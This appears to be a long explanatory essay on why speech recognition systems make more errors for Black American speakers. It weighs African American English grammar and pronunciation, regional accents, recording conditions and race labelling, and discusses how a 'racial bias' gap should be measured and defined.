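Bigger or better-trained systems made fewer errors overall, but the missing copula affected them at least as much. It had an effect of 13.0 points on the larger version of wav2vec 2.0 and 11.1 points on the smaller one, although the researchers didn't test whether that difference could be due to chance. The same comparison isn't possible for Whisper because the study included only its smallest version.

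Recording conditions may also explain part of the missing copula's effect. The utterances with and without "is" came in different proportions from different parts of CORAAL, and Li and colleagues had found large differences in audio quality between those parts. Giving each speaker a baseline only partly corrects for this.

### Does the system write "she's" where the speaker said "she"?

If someone says "she happy" and the system outputs "she's happy", that counts as an error against CORAAL's transcript, although someone reading captions would barely notice. Mojarad and Tang didn't check what the systems wrote where speakers left out the copula, so their study doesn't show how many of the extra errors were of this kind.

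A rough calculation suggests that adding "is" or "are" could account for most of the extra errors. Le's 2021 master's thesis, *Race and Regionality on the ASpIRE ASR Model*, lists 508,430 words in 79,213 utterances from the newer Washington interviews, or about six words per utterance. In a six-word utterance, one added "is" raises the WER by 17 points, so the systems would have to add the word in about 60% to 80% of cases to produce an average effect of 10 to 14 points. But the utterances in the 2026 study had to have a place for "is" or "are", so they may have been longer than average. If they averaged ten words, adding "is" every time would raise the WER by only 10 points, and something else would have to explain any effect above that.

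Part of the effect could be arithmetic. One mistake in "they are walking too fast" gives a WER of 0.20. The same mistake in "they walking too fast" gives 0.25, because the transcript has one fewer word.

Still, the systems seem to have done more than add a missing word. The effect was just as large in wav2vec 2.0, which had no separate language model to favour standard grammar. When the copula was missing, all five systems were also less likely to correctly transcribe a different word in the utterance, the one with the consonant cluster. Adding an "is" wouldn't usually garble another word. But people may leave out "is" more often when they talk fast and casually, which could cause errors throughout the utterance.

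Human transcribers also standardise grammar. *Quantification of stylistic differences in human- and ASR-produced transcripts* (Heuser, Kendall and colleagues, 2024) compared four professional transcripts of the same ten hours of CORAAL. The WER of one human transcript scored against another was between 10% and 20%. Fillers, repetitions and false starts were the largest category of differences, followed by AAE grammar. The transcription company Rev tells its transcribers to "use English grammar conventions while maintaining the integrity of what was spoken", which leaves it unclear whether they should change "she happy" to "she is happy". Rev trains its own ASR system on their transcripts, so the system can learn to standardise grammar too.

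Heuser and colleagues found that the choice of reference transcript could change a system's word error rate by five points. If CORAAL's transcribers had added the "is" that speakers left out, the null-copula effect would be smaller and might reverse.

### Habitual "be"

Changing an AAE sentence into standard grammar can also change its meaning. "I be in my office by 7:30" means the speaker is usually there by then. If a system writes "I'll be in my office by 7:30", it turns a statement about a habit into a plan for a single day.

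Martin and Tang (2020), in *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, used the habitual "be" to test whether grammar causes errors independently of pronunciation. "Be" sounds the same in "I be in my office", where it is habitual, as in "he wanted to be a lawyer", so if systems do worse on the habitual "be", its pronunciation is unlikely to be the reason. They ran Google's service and DeepSpeech, an open system, on 376 habitual and 2,974 other uses of "be" from CORAAL. They counted a habitual "be" as correct only if the output kept the habitual meaning.

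Google transcribed 33% of the habitual uses of "be" correctly and 72% of the other uses. DeepSpeech transcribed 8% and 39% correctly. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for background noise, speaking speed and errors in the neighbouring words. The words near habitual "be" also had more errors. Google's word error rate on the words before "be" was 0.55 when it was habitual and 0.37 when it wasn't.

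More context didn't always improve accuracy. With a speaker's whole turn instead of a single utterance, Google's accuracy rose from 72% to 77% on ordinary "be" but fell from 33% to 29% on habitual "be". That would happen if Google's software had learned what usually surrounds "be" in standard English and gave those patterns more weight than the audio. DeepSpeech improved on both with the longer recordings, from 39% to 49% on ordinary "be" and from 8% to 15% on habitual "be".

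### Was the 2020 study wrong about pronunciation?

Koenecke and colleagues concluded that most of the racial gap came from how systems handle sound. That conclusion can be consistent with these large grammatical effects, because a feature can cause many errors where it occurs and still contribute little to the average if it is rare.

In the 150 snippets that a linguist coded, AAE grammar appeared about once every 94 words. Even if each instance had caused two extra errors, grammar would have added only about two percentage points to the Black speakers' WER. The gap was 16 points, so pronunciation, or something else that affects the sound, must account for most of it.

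But someone who leaves out "is" several times a minute will have far more of these errors than the average Black speaker in the 2020 study. Mojarad and Tang note that this feature, called the null copula, tends to be more common among speakers from lower social classes.

### Which pronunciations matter?

Le's thesis compared the WER of ASpIRE, a Kaldi system, for Black speakers from four of the CORAAL cities. It was 28% for Rochester, 37% for Washington, 42% for Atlanta and 51% for Princeville. The WER was 24% for CallHome, a collection of phone calls that Le treats as mainly white, Northern speech, although it doesn't record the callers' race.

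To see which sounds caused the errors, Le grouped 333 common one-syllable words by the sounds they contain. Some groups contained consonants that AAE speakers often change, such as the "th" in "that". Others contained vowels that differ between regions, such as the one in "ride", which many Southerners pronounce as a single long "ah".

Le concludes that both AAE and Southern pronunciation raised the error rate. But the gap between Princeville and Rochester hardly depended on which sounds a word contained. Princeville's error rate was 24 points higher on all the common words, 26 points higher on those with AAE consonants, and 24 points higher on those with regional vowels. Something that affected nearly every word, such as the Princeville cassettes or faster speech, would explain that pattern better than a few sounds.

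The difference between Princeville and Rochester was slightly larger for two groups of words. It was 31 points for words ending in "r" and 28 for words with the "ride" vowel, compared with 21 to 27 for the other nine groups. Black Southerners often drop the "r" and use a single vowel in words like "ride", so these pronunciations may have caused some errors beyond whatever made Princeville's speech hard to transcribe in general. This evidence is weak because Le grouped the words using a dictionary and didn't check how the speakers pronounced them.

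Speech rhythm is another possible cause. In *Exploring Sources of Racial Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition* (Lai and Holliday, 2023), 20 Black teenagers from Pennsylvania and 19 white adults from Pennsylvania and Tennessee read the same paragraph aloud. Deepgram, a commercial system, had a word error rate about eight percentage points higher for the Black speakers. It made more errors on phrases with more variable vowel length when the speaker was Black, but fewer when the speaker was white.

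This doesn't mean that rhythm caused the gap. Among the Black speakers, less variation in vowel length went with fewer errors, and their vowel lengths varied less on average than the white speakers', so their rhythm should have led to fewer errors. The groups also differed in age, and the researchers recorded the teenagers at school and the adults over the internet. Lai and Holliday point out that vowel length is also highly variable in Southern English, so rhythm isn't purely an ethnic feature.

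### Who uses each feature?

The table lists eight features often associated with AAE. Several of the effects on ASR are only rough indications, because researchers have rarely studied a single pronunciation in isolation. The figures for "that" come from *Self-supervised Speech Representations Still Struggle with African American Vernacular English*, in which Chang, Chou and colleagues tested four systems on CORAAL.

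| Feature | Example | Who uses it | Measured effect on ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consonant cluster reduction | "tes'" for "test" | Speakers of AAE, white Southern, Appalachian and standard English, at different rates | Up to about 3 points of WER (Mojarad and Tang) |
| Null copula | "she happy" | Mainly AAE speakers; some white Southerners leave out "are" | 9.7 to 13.6 points of WER (Mojarad and Tang) |
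| Habitual "be" | "I be in my office by 7:30" | AAE speakers | Google got 33% right, compared with 72% of other uses of "be" (Martin and Tang) |
| Pin–pen merger | "pin" for "pen" | AAE speakers and white Southerners | 4 of Apple's 1,854 errors on Black speakers in Washington State (Scott and colleagues) |
| One-vowel "time" | "tahm" | AAE speakers and white Southerners | Not isolated; 81% of words with this vowel correct in Rochester, 52% in Princeville (Le) |
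| r-deletion | "sistuh" for "sister" | AAE speakers in some regions, ChicanX speakers, fewer white Southerners than in the past | Not isolated; 75% of words ending in "r" correct in Rochester, 44% in Princeville (Le) |
| th-stopping | "dat" for "that" | AAE and ChicanX speakers, among others | "That" became "dat" 69 times across four systems (Chang and colleagues) |
| Completive "done" | "it done changed name" | AAE speakers and some white Southerners | Five systems had trouble with it, but the size of the effect is unclear (Chang and colleagues, citing a 2022 dissertation) |

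The only features that belong mainly to African American English (AAE) are two grammatical ones, habitual "be" and the null copula. The pronunciation features all occur in other dialects too. For example, Serditova and Tang describe th-stopping and r-deletion as common in both AAE and ChicanX English.

*Layer-wise Probing of wav2vec 2.0 and Whisper for Consonant Cluster Reduction* (2026) notes that linguists generally treat cluster reduction as a feature that occurs across dialects, not as an ethnic one. It also causes recognition errors across dialects. Serditova and Tang, for example, report that it was one source of errors in a study of Appalachian English.

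Some details of how people shorten consonant clusters vary by region. Mojarad and Tang cite research by the linguist Walt Wolfram on two tendencies. People drop the final consonant more often before another consonant, as in "wes' side", than before a vowel, as in "west end". They also drop it more often in a word like "wind" than in one like "guessed", where the last sound marks the past tense. The following sound has the larger effect in standard and Appalachian English, but among working-class Southerners, both Black and white, it matters more whether the consonant marks the past tense.

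Dropping "r", as in "sistuh" for "sister", is both a regional and an ethnic feature. It was once widespread among Americans of all backgrounds. White Southerners have since largely started pronouncing the "r", while many Black Southerners haven't, so it now tends to distinguish Black from white speakers within the South. But it also varies by place among Black speakers. Le cites a study that found a clear difference between African Americans in Memphis, Tennessee, and Davenport, Iowa. If an ASR system makes errors on "sistuh", one can't tell whether the cause is regional or ethnic without knowing who else in the same town talks that way.

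### What dialect density can't show

AAE features are also associated with errors in systems other than the companies' 2019 ones. Chang and colleagues ran their four systems on the same 150 coded snippets and found correlations of 0.44 to 0.61 between dialect density and WER, compared with 0.74 in the 2020 study. WER was 8 to 11 points higher for every extra feature per ten words, or roughly one extra error per feature.

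This is more than the features themselves seem likely to cause. A missing copula might well cause about one error, but seven in eight of the features in those snippets were pronunciations. The largest effect of cluster reduction in the 2026 study, an odds ratio of 2.16, can lower the chance of getting a word right by at most 19 percentage points, or about a fifth of an error. Dropping "r" or changing "th" may cause more errors, and poor coding probably hid part of the effect of cluster reduction. Even so, the difference between one error and a fifth of an error suggests that people who use many AAE features also differ in other ways that cause errors. They may have unusual vowels that the linguist didn't count, talk faster, or, like the Princeville speakers, appear on worse recordings.

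Some of those differences, and part of the density score, could be regional. For example, the linguist counted "done" in "it done changed name" as an AAE feature, but some white people in eastern North Carolina might say it too.

A link between dialect density and errors therefore supports the ethnic explanation only to the extent that the features causing the errors aren't also regional. Two groups can share a feature but use it at different rates. Black residents of a town might shorten consonant clusters twice as often as their white neighbours, which would be an ethnic difference in the use of a regional or general feature. The 2020 study scored dialect density only for Black speakers, so it can't show whether such a difference exists.

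Chang and colleagues' results also help in judging how much region matters, because their white speakers came from across the United States. The Nationwide Speech Project recorded these speakers, aged 18 to 25, in a soundproofed booth, with ten from each of six dialect regions, including the South. The four systems' average WER ranged from 27.5% for the Midland to 34.5% for the Mid-Atlantic, so the white Southerners' rate was at most seven points above the lowest regional rate. The difference between the white speakers as a whole and the Black speakers in CORAAL was 12.5 points.

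This is some evidence that a white Southern accent doesn't raise error rates enough to explain the whole racial gap. The comparison between regions is unusually fair because everyone was recorded in a booth under the same conditions. The comparison with CORAAL is less fair because the booth recordings scored higher on an automatic rating of audio quality (3.0 out of 5, versus 2.3 for CORAAL). Ten young adults also can't represent the South. Older rural Southerners, who would be a better match for many people in Princeville, may have much stronger accents.

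## What goes wrong when race stands in for dialect?

Researchers often sort speakers by race and then use dialect to explain the difference in error rates. Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of voice commands, has labels for ethnicity, age, gender, income and first language, but none for dialect. Veliche and colleagues still attribute the higher error rate for its Black speakers to AAE pronunciation, citing an earlier study of other recordings. They may be right, but they don't report how many of the 180 Black participants used AAE in their commands.

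### One system, two racial gaps

Suppose that dense AAE, meaning speech with many AAE features, raises a person's WER by 20 percentage points, and that race makes no further difference. Everyone who doesn't use dense AAE has a WER of 15%, whether they are Black or white. If none of the white speakers use it, then:

racial gap = 20 points × share of Black speakers who use dense AAE

| Black speakers who use dense AAE | Average WER, Black speakers | Average WER, white speakers | Racial gap (points) |
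|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 27% | 15% | 12 |
| 20% | 19% | 15% | 4 |

The system is the same in both rows. A company that tested it on the first sample one year and the second sample the next could announce that it had cut the racial gap by two-thirds without changing the software. The averages are also misleading about individuals, since every Black speaker in the first sample has a WER of either 15% or 35%, not the average of 27%.

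Small samples make this worse. Researchers could recruit only three Black speakers, as in the Washington State studies, from a population in which 60% use dense AAE. There would be a 22% chance that all three use it, which would give a gap of 20 points, and a 6% chance that none do, which would give no gap. Recording the same three people for longer wouldn't change these odds.

The 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues had the same problem with real speakers, because the size of its gap depended on how many came from Princeville and how many from Rochester. The share of people who use dense AAE also depends on class, age and setting, and nobody knows what it is among a given product's users. *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English with Audio Classification* (Garg, Huo and colleagues, 2023) cites an estimate that over 30 million people use AAE daily, but that could include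 people who speak it at home and switch to more standard English when they talk to a phone.

Linguists once encouraged the idea that a single label was enough. Le writes that they long thought AAE was uniform across the country, a belief later research has challenged. In *Toward Responsible ASR for African American English Speakers*, Cunningham, Adjagbodjou and colleagues (2025) write that early studies concentrated on working-class Black men in cities, while recent ones have found a lot of variation by gender, place and age. Of the 44 papers they reviewed on fairness in speech and language technology for speakers of AAE and similar varieties, only two came from linguistics, compared with 31 from machine learning and language processing.

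Replacing the label "Black" with the label "African American English (AAE)" would solve only part of the problem. A developer who tested a system on AAE speakers from Washington, DC, and found few errors could still release a system that often misrecognized older AAE speakers in rural North Carolina.

### Recordings chosen for their dialect

The linguists who built CORAAL wanted to document African American speech in different regions. Such interviews aim to get people talking much as they would with friends, which is when many people use the most AAE. The choice of places matters too, because rural Princeville supplied more than a quarter of the Black speakers in the 2020 study, while most Black Americans live in or near cities.

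This helps anyone who wants to know how well software handles AAE, because a random sample of Black Americans might contain too little of it. It becomes a problem when people quote the 16-point gap as if it applied to all Black users. To estimate the gap for all Black users, researchers would need to know how often those users speak each kind of English to the product, and then weight the error rates accordingly.

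Researchers sometimes openly select participants by dialect. Liang and Wassink (2026), in *This Wasn't Made for Me*, surveyed people in Atlanta, on the Gulf Coast, in Miami Beach and in Tucson about their experiences with speech recognition. They recruited 494 people and kept the 215 who had the right linguistic and demographic background and had answered nearly all the questions. All 215 described themselves as speakers of underrepresented dialects. Most felt that the technology failed to consider their cultural background, but that finding can't be extended to, for example, all Black residents of Atlanta. Where researchers recruit within a city also matters. Liang and Wassink found their Atlanta participants at community centers and at a conference of Black engineers, and the people at each may speak quite differently.

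In Fair-Speech, which didn't select speakers by dialect, Whisper large-v2's error gap between Black and white speakers was between five and six points. This isn't an estimate for all Black users, because the participants volunteered for paid work and gave short commands. Commands may contain less African American English than conversation. If so, the gap would be larger when the same people dictate a long message to a friend.

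### "White" as the default

A racial gap also depends on which white speakers are in the comparison. Le used a collection of phone calls to represent "standard (White) American English", and Koenecke and colleagues used white Californians. In the recordings Chang and colleagues tested, white speakers' error rates varied by up to seven points between regions, so the choice of region can change a racial gap by that much.

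*Speaking of accent* (Prinos, Patwari and Power, 2024) reviewed 22 speech research papers from 2022 that mentioned accent or dialect, all from leading journals and conferences. Six described some speakers as having no accent. Twenty treated one accent as the standard, but only three of those specified which one.

Just two of the papers named an accent by race, and both did so only for Black speakers. One of them listed "Southern American English" alongside AAE. Prinos and colleagues point out that "Southern American English" sounds purely regional but refers to an accent whose speakers are mostly white, and that Black and white Southerners have distinct accents. With these labels, a researcher can easily forget that Black Southerners have a regional accent too, and attribute all the recognition errors on their speech to AAE.

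Prinos and colleagues recommend that researchers always name the accents they study, even if the accent is "white, non-immigrant, middle-to-upper class, Midwestern, US English". Where the speakers' backgrounds are unknown, researchers should say so. The sample covers a single year and includes papers on French, Mandarin and other languages, so it can't show how common these habits are in American research on racial gaps. But the advice would have helped in that research. Readers who saw a headline about "Black speakers from three eastern communities and white Californians" could ask about the regional difference, which "Black and white speakers" hides.

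### Where race labels come from

Race can mean several things in a dataset. *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes the race that people tick on a form from the race that others assign to them, and both from physical traits such as skin colour. The recorded race can depend on who reports it, and the paper cites health research in which people's own descriptions of their race differed from their medical records or death certificates.

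Fair-Speech uses the race that participants reported for themselves. Self-report is probably the best source for a study of race, but it gives no information about how a person talks. In other cases researchers assign the race, as Le did with the phone calls, and some of those callers may have been Black.

Judging race by ear would be worse, because the label would itself depend on dialect. In the example above, a listener might label every speaker of dense AAE as Black and everyone else as white. The "racial gap" in the first sample would then be 20 points instead of 12, because the Black speakers with low error rates would count as white.

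Some datasets label people by skin tone. *Towards Measuring Fairness in AI* (2021) describes Casual Conversations, a collection of short videos of 3,011 people. Participants gave their own age and gender, but their skin tone was labeled on the Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists developed to classify how skin reacts to the sun. The paper acknowledges that the scale works less well for people with darker skin.

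A follow-up, *Casual Conversations Dataset Transcriptions* (2021), used the soundtracks to test speech recognition and found significant differences in WER between skin tone categories. The paper acknowledges that skin tone is "suboptimal in measuring an auditory phenomenon". Skin tone doesn't affect how speech sounds, so the differences must come from something associated with it, such as dialect, first language or recording equipment, but the labels can't show which.

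Other researchers combine demographic information with place. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), a study of emotion-detection software, used demographics to estimate who was more likely to speak AAE. The paper acknowledges that race and dialect don't always match, and it covers only Los Angeles to reduce regional variation. This precaution is sensible, but it doesn't address differences of class, age or setting within the city.

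### Google's AAE classifier

In a 2023 study, Garg and colleagues at Google tried to identify AAE from audio. They wanted to improve a system that transcribes short voice searches, but they had few such recordings from AAE speakers. They had many anonymous searches without dialect labels, so they trained a classifier to find the AAE among them.

The classifier was trained on about 20 hours of CORAAL interviews and 23 hours of AAE from YouTube. The contrasting examples were 18 hours of mainstream American English from YouTube and from American recordings in Common Voice, Mozilla's public speech collection. The classifier scored each clip from 0 to 1. Garg and colleagues counted clips that scored at least 0.7 as AAE and clips below 0.4 as other English.

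They combined these scores with rough locations, which they call a "loose proxy" for dialect. One set of searches came from parts of the South where AAE is common, and another from the 70 largest metropolitan areas. The classifier counted 8.4 million clips from the two sets as AAE. A larger speech recognition model transcribed these clips, and the researchers used the transcripts to fine-tune the voice search system.

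On the main test, the WER for AAE fell from 6.5% to 6.0%, while the rate for other English stayed at 5.2%. The gap therefore shrank from 1.3 points to 0.8, which is the 38.5% reduction that Garg and colleagues report:

(1.3 − 0.8) / 1.3 = 0.385

But that figure depends on the test. The AAE clips in the main test came from the South, and the other clips came from regions where mainstream English is common, so the comparison mixes region with ethnic dialect, much as the 2020 study did. In a second test, which used AAE and other English from the 70 metropolitan areas, the gap shrank by only about 15%.

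| Clips used for fine-tuning | Main test: AAE | Main test: other English | Metropolitan test: AAE | Metropolitan test: other English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5% | 5.2% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| South and metropolitan areas | 6.0% | 5.2% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| Metropolitan areas only | 6.3% | 5.4% | 6.4% | 4.4% |
| South only | 6.1% | 5.5% | 6.4% | 4.5% |

Garg and colleagues conclude that location is useful for choosing training data, because the Southern clips reduced the gap more than the metropolitan clips did, even though there were about half as many. But the Southern clips led to fewer AAE errors only on the main test, where the AAE speakers were also Southern. On the metropolitan test, the two sets of clips gave the same AAE error rate, so the system may have learned something about Southern speech in general. The differences are also small, and the paper gives no confidence intervals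 for them.

It is also unclear what the classifier detected. CORAAL consists of relaxed interviews and Common Voice mostly of volunteers reading sentences aloud, so the classifier could have learned to tell conversation from reading. It could also have learned the sound of particular microphones or rooms. Lin and colleagues describe recording channels as a possible stand-in for demographic groups. The classifier may also have detected Southern accents, since Black and white Southerners share some pronunciations. Some Common Voice volunteers may speak AAE, which would train the classifier to label AAE as non-AAE.

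The classifier probably detected dialect to some extent. One version separated African American English (AAE) from mainstream English within YouTube, where differences between collections matter less. It found all the AAE clips, and 88% of the clips it labelled AAE were correct. On 100 voice searches that people had labelled by dialect, 89% of the classifier's AAE labels were correct (precision), and it found 95% of the AAE searches (recall).

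On the full set of voice searches, though, precision was 79% and recall was only 31%, so the classifier missed more than two-thirds of the AAE clips, perhaps those with fewer or less familiar AAE features. Because the classifier also selected the test clips, the reported improvement doesn't cover the speakers it missed. Garg and colleagues recognise this and recommend testing on speech that the classifier didn't select.

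A simple check would be to run the classifier on Black and white Southerners recorded by one team in the same way. If it gave high scores to many of the white speakers, some of the "AAE" in Google's training data would be Southern English. Garg and colleagues list one improvement that could come from training on either dialect. The original system transcribed "car" as "cough", and the fine-tuned one got it right, but some Southerners who don't speak AAE also drop that "r".

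### Race as a bundle of parts

Political scientists have faced a similar problem in studying the effects of race. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'* (Sen and Wasow, 2016) proposes treating race as a collection of elements that researchers can study separately. *Race as a ‘Bundle of Sticks’ featured on Vox* (Wasow, 2015) quotes a summary that lists skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status as examples. Researchers cannot randomly assign people a race, but they can vary some of these elements. The lecture slides *Race as a Bundle of Sticks* (Wasow and Sen, 2025) advise choosing an element that can change and is relevant to the research question.

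Sen and Wasow describe two kinds of study. One varies a racial cue, as when researchers send employers similar CVs with different names. The other compares members of the same racial group who differ in one element of race. The dialect density analysis in the 2020 study resembles the second kind because it compared Black speakers who used different amounts of AAE.

Treating race as a bundle of elements suits speech recognition well, because most of those elements can't affect the software directly. A system that receives only audio doesn't receive skin colour or surname. Class and neighbourhood can matter only through what reaches the microphone, such as dialect, word choice or background noise. A race label combines all these elements, so comparing error rates by race can reveal a gap but not which element to address.

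Weinberger (2021), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Status of Race*, objects that some cues aren't part of race. A name on a CV matters because employers treat it as a sign of the applicant's race. But an unfamiliar pronunciation can cause a speech recognition error without the system first inferring the speaker's race. A white person who pronounced every word the same way as a Black person should get much the same transcript.

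Weinberger also objects that the metaphor of a bundle doesn't explain which elements belong in it, and this criticism is harder to answer. If a Black resident of Princeville says "sistuh", the pronunciation could be attributed to race, region or both.

### The case for race labels

Dialect labels can't easily replace race labels, partly because they take so much work to produce. People can state their race in seconds, but a linguist has to listen to each recording to measure dialect density. Most collections include speakers' race but not their dialect density.

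A civil rights audit also has to measure race. Hanna and colleagues list race, colour, national origin, religion, sex, age and disability as the classes that US discrimination law protects, and dialect isn't among them. An audit that recorded only dialect couldn't establish whether Black customers got worse service than white ones. Describing the problem only as one of accent could weaken a complaint, because US employers can legally fire someone whose accent "seriously interferes" with their job performance, according to Prinos and colleagues.

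Hanna and colleagues also reject a proposal to replace racial categories with similar ones that an algorithm derives from data on segregation. They argue that race affects people's lives even though societies invented it, and that people would interpret the new categories as race anyway. Similarly, if a company reported error rates only by Google's classifier score, Black users whose speech got a low score would count as speakers of "other English", and any problems they had would disappear from the racial comparison.

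Sometimes a race label reveals a problem that other labels obscure. On Fair-Speech, Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 6.1% for native English speakers and 3.8% for everyone else. When Herron and colleagues tested three other systems and divided the native speakers by ethnicity, only the Black native speakers had clearly higher error rates. Without the ethnicity labels, researchers could easily have wrongly concluded that speech recognition handles foreign accents better than native ones in general.

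Dialect labels also contain errors, as the disagreements between Mojarad and Tang's two coders showed. Cunningham and colleagues warn that annotators who don't know AAE may mislabel it or apply stereotypes to its speakers. A coder who expects Black speakers to drop the "t" in "test" may hear it dropped when they pronounce it, and may not notice when a white Californian drops it. The dialect score would then partly measure the coder's ideas about race. Readers usually can't check for this, because researchers rarely describe their annotators. Only one of the 22 papers that Prinos and colleagues read gave any information about the annotators' own accents.

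Researchers can avoid choosing between race and accent labels by collecting both. *FairLENS* (2024) describes a speech collection for testing software that police might use, in which more than 2,300 participants reported their race and accent separately. Such data let researchers compare Black and white speakers who report the same accent, or Black speakers who report different ones. The accent labels still depend on how accurately people describe their own speech, and someone who grew up hearing that their accent is the normal one may report having none.

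## Is a gap that runs through dialect still racial bias?

Researchers who know each speaker's race, region and dialect still have to decide which speakers to compare. A system can look biased in one comparison and fair in another, and people who disagree about "racial bias" often have different comparisons in mind.

### How race comes to affect error rates

Race can affect the error rate only through the words and sounds the system receives. For example, Black children who grow up in segregated neighbourhoods and schools are more likely to learn AAE, and some AAE features, such as leaving out "is", are associated with many more transcription errors.

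Region shapes dialect too. Many people in eastern North Carolina have a Southern accent, whether they are Black or white. More than half of Black Americans live in the South, a much larger share than among white Americans. So a system that does badly on Southern accents will make more errors on Black Americans on average, even if it does equally badly on Black and white Southerners.

Recording conditions act separately from dialect, and they affect a racial comparison only if one group has worse recordings than the other.

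Names can also cause errors, even for a Black user with an entirely mainstream accent. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, asked 30 African Americans to keep a diary of their experiences with voice technology. One of them, from New Jersey, suspected that programmers had entered only "common non-ethnic names". A Gulf Coast participant in Liang and Wassink's survey reported that Siri called the wrong person when asked for contacts whose names have "black cultural roots".

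### Three gaps in one system

Suppose a system has a WER of 15% for people who have neither a Southern accent nor AAE. A Southern accent adds 5 percentage points, and AAE adds 10:

WER = 15 + 5 (if Southern) + 10 (if AAE)

Suppose also that 60% of Black speakers and 30% of white speakers are Southern, and that half the Black speakers in each region use AAE but no white speakers do. The averages are then:

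Black speakers: 15 + (0.6 × 5) + (0.5 × 10) = 23%

White speakers: 15 + (0.3 × 5) = 16.5%

| Comparison | Gap (points) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| All Black and white speakers (total gap) | 6.5 | Do Black users get worse service than white users? |
| Black and white speakers from the same region (within-region gap) | 5 | Do Black users get worse service than white users who live near them? |
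| Black and white speakers with the same dialect (same-dialect gap) | 0 | Does anything besides dialect cause more errors for Black users? |

All three figures are correct. The total gap is 1.5 points larger than the within-region gap because more of the Black speakers are Southern.

### Why adjusting for dialect can hide unequal service

In the example, the average WER is 23% for Black speakers and 16.5% for white speakers, but there is no gap between Black and white speakers of the same dialect. Someone who reported only the within-dialect comparison could wrongly conclude that the system serves both groups equally. Black speakers still get more errors on average because they more often speak dialects that the system recognizes less accurately.

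Most claims of racial bias in speech recognition are about errors on African American English (AAE). Koenecke and colleagues, for instance, argued that software did badly on AAE, not that it would fail a Black person who sounded exactly like a white Californian. Adjusting for dialect removes those errors from the comparison, so finding no remaining gap doesn't contradict their claim.

The adjusted comparison also leaves out the AAE speakers, because the example has no white AAE speakers to compare them with. The same-dialect gap therefore covers only the half of the Black speakers with the fewest errors.

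The Black speakers who remain may be unusual too. In a relaxed interview, a Black speaker with no AAE features might be someone who speaks carefully in front of strangers, while a white speaker with none could be talking casually. Careful speech is easier to transcribe, so comparing the two could hide a disadvantage for Black speakers.

Many people also change how they talk so that the software will work. In Liang and Wassink's survey, 58% of the Atlanta participants said they switched dialects or modified their speech when a system failed. One Gulf Coast participant said, "I put on my white voice when I use it." If a company calculated error rates from its customers' recordings, it might count that person as a speaker of mainstream English with few recognition errors. Half of the survey's participants also said they had given up on the technology when it failed, and people who give up don't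 appear in those recordings at all. Even the total gap in such recordings may therefore be smaller than the real one.

The same-dialect gap is still useful for finding causes. If it isn't zero, something besides dialect, such as names or background noise, is raising Black users' error rate, and training the system on more AAE may not help.

### Is region a confounder or part of racial history?

Researchers who want to know how well software handles Black and white neighbours should treat region as a confounder and compare people from the same place.

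But racial history shaped where Black Americans live. Slavery concentrated them in the South. In the Great Migration, between about 1910 and 1970, some six million left for cities in the North and West, where landlords, lenders and governments restricted where they could live. Formerly enslaved people founded Princeville after the Civil War. If living in Princeville is partly a consequence of race in America, region is a mediator, and adjusting for it removes from the measured gap some of the unequal service that Black Americans get because of that history.

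Both arguments are reasonable, and data can't settle which is right because the arguments are about different questions. A national audit of service to Black customers should include the regional part of the gap, while a study of whether a system has trouble with AAE should exclude it.

But the historical argument doesn't apply to the contrast between the East and California in the 2020 study. The white speakers were all Californian because the study took them from a Californian collection, not because segregation had put white Americans there. Region is therefore a confounder in that study.

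Migration also makes it harder to say which errors are regional, because the same pronunciation can count as regional in one place and ethnic in another. Black migrants took Southern pronunciations, such as "pin" for "pen", to places where most white residents didn't use them. If a system mistranscribes "pen" for people who say "pin", those errors may add little to the racial gap in North Carolina but a good deal to the racial gap in Seattle.

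### What makes a gap racial?

One could argue that "racial bias" is the wrong name for errors that white speakers with the same accent also get. If a system mistranscribes "time" when someone says "tahm", it will do so for a white Tennessean as well as a Black one. Calling this racial bias ignores the white Tennessean and encourages developers to look for a problem with race instead of with how the system recognizes a vowel. The term may also lead people to blame race for ordinary failures. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that phones might dial the wrong contact just as often for people who don't speak AAE, in which case the mistake wouldn't show that the technology was less inclusive of Black users.

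This argument is convincing for pronunciations that Black and white people in a region share and use about equally often. It doesn't work for habitual "be" or most cases of a missing "is", which belong mainly to AAE, or for shared features that Black speakers use much more often.

The opposing view is that worse service for a racial group is racial bias, whatever causes it. Wassink's definition of racial bias doesn't require intent to harm. In an organisation, it includes unequal access to the organisation's beneficial work and a failure to examine disparities with the aim of fixing them. One reason to accept this view is that almost no gap in speech recognition, however large, could count as racial bias if bias required a system to use race directly. The association between AAE and race also isn't a coincidence, since segregation has helped to keep the dialect distinct.

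However, on this view, whether a system is biased can change while the software stays the same. A system that did badly only on Southern accents would be racially biased in the United States today, but not if Black and white Americans were equally likely to live in the South. Defenders of the view can accept this because they are judging how a product serves its actual users, but they then need to say which population they mean.

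Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, look for bias in developers' decisions instead. They argue that whoever chooses the recordings used to train and test a system is in effect setting a language policy, even if the company has never written one down. *Connecting the Dots* makes the same argument about benchmarks.

Their best evidence comes from three American speech collections of the late 1980s and early 1990s, which researchers were still using as benchmarks in the 2020s. TIMIT contains 630 speakers of eight "major dialects of American English", Switchboard has phone calls between 543 strangers, and CallHome has 120 calls between friends or relatives. The designers of all three tried to include some regional variation but didn't make AAE a priority. Most of TIMIT's speakers worked for Texas Instruments in Dallas, and most speakers in all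 three collections appear to be white.

This history weakens the argument that AAE speakers suffer only from a general neglect of dialects, because the designers looked for regional dialect differences. But the collections make up very little of current systems' training data, so they are better evidence of how developers test systems than of why those systems make errors.

Markl and McNulty also repeat an account from Ruha Benjamin's book *Race After Technology*. In 2015, a researcher working on Siri asked why Apple was developing support for Singaporean English but not AAE. The supervisor replied, "Well, Apple products are for the premium market." This is one second-hand anecdote, but if it is accurate, Apple knew about AAE and decided against supporting it. Markl and McNulty connect this with the 2020 study, in which Apple's system had the highest error rate for Black speakers. It also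 had the highest error rate for white speakers, though, so the decision can't explain all of its poor performance.

Focusing on decisions allows developers to be held responsible for a gap without proof that it is purely ethnic. But a careless decision and a careful one can produce the same error rate, so auditors need to know how the company built and tested its system, and companies publish little about that.

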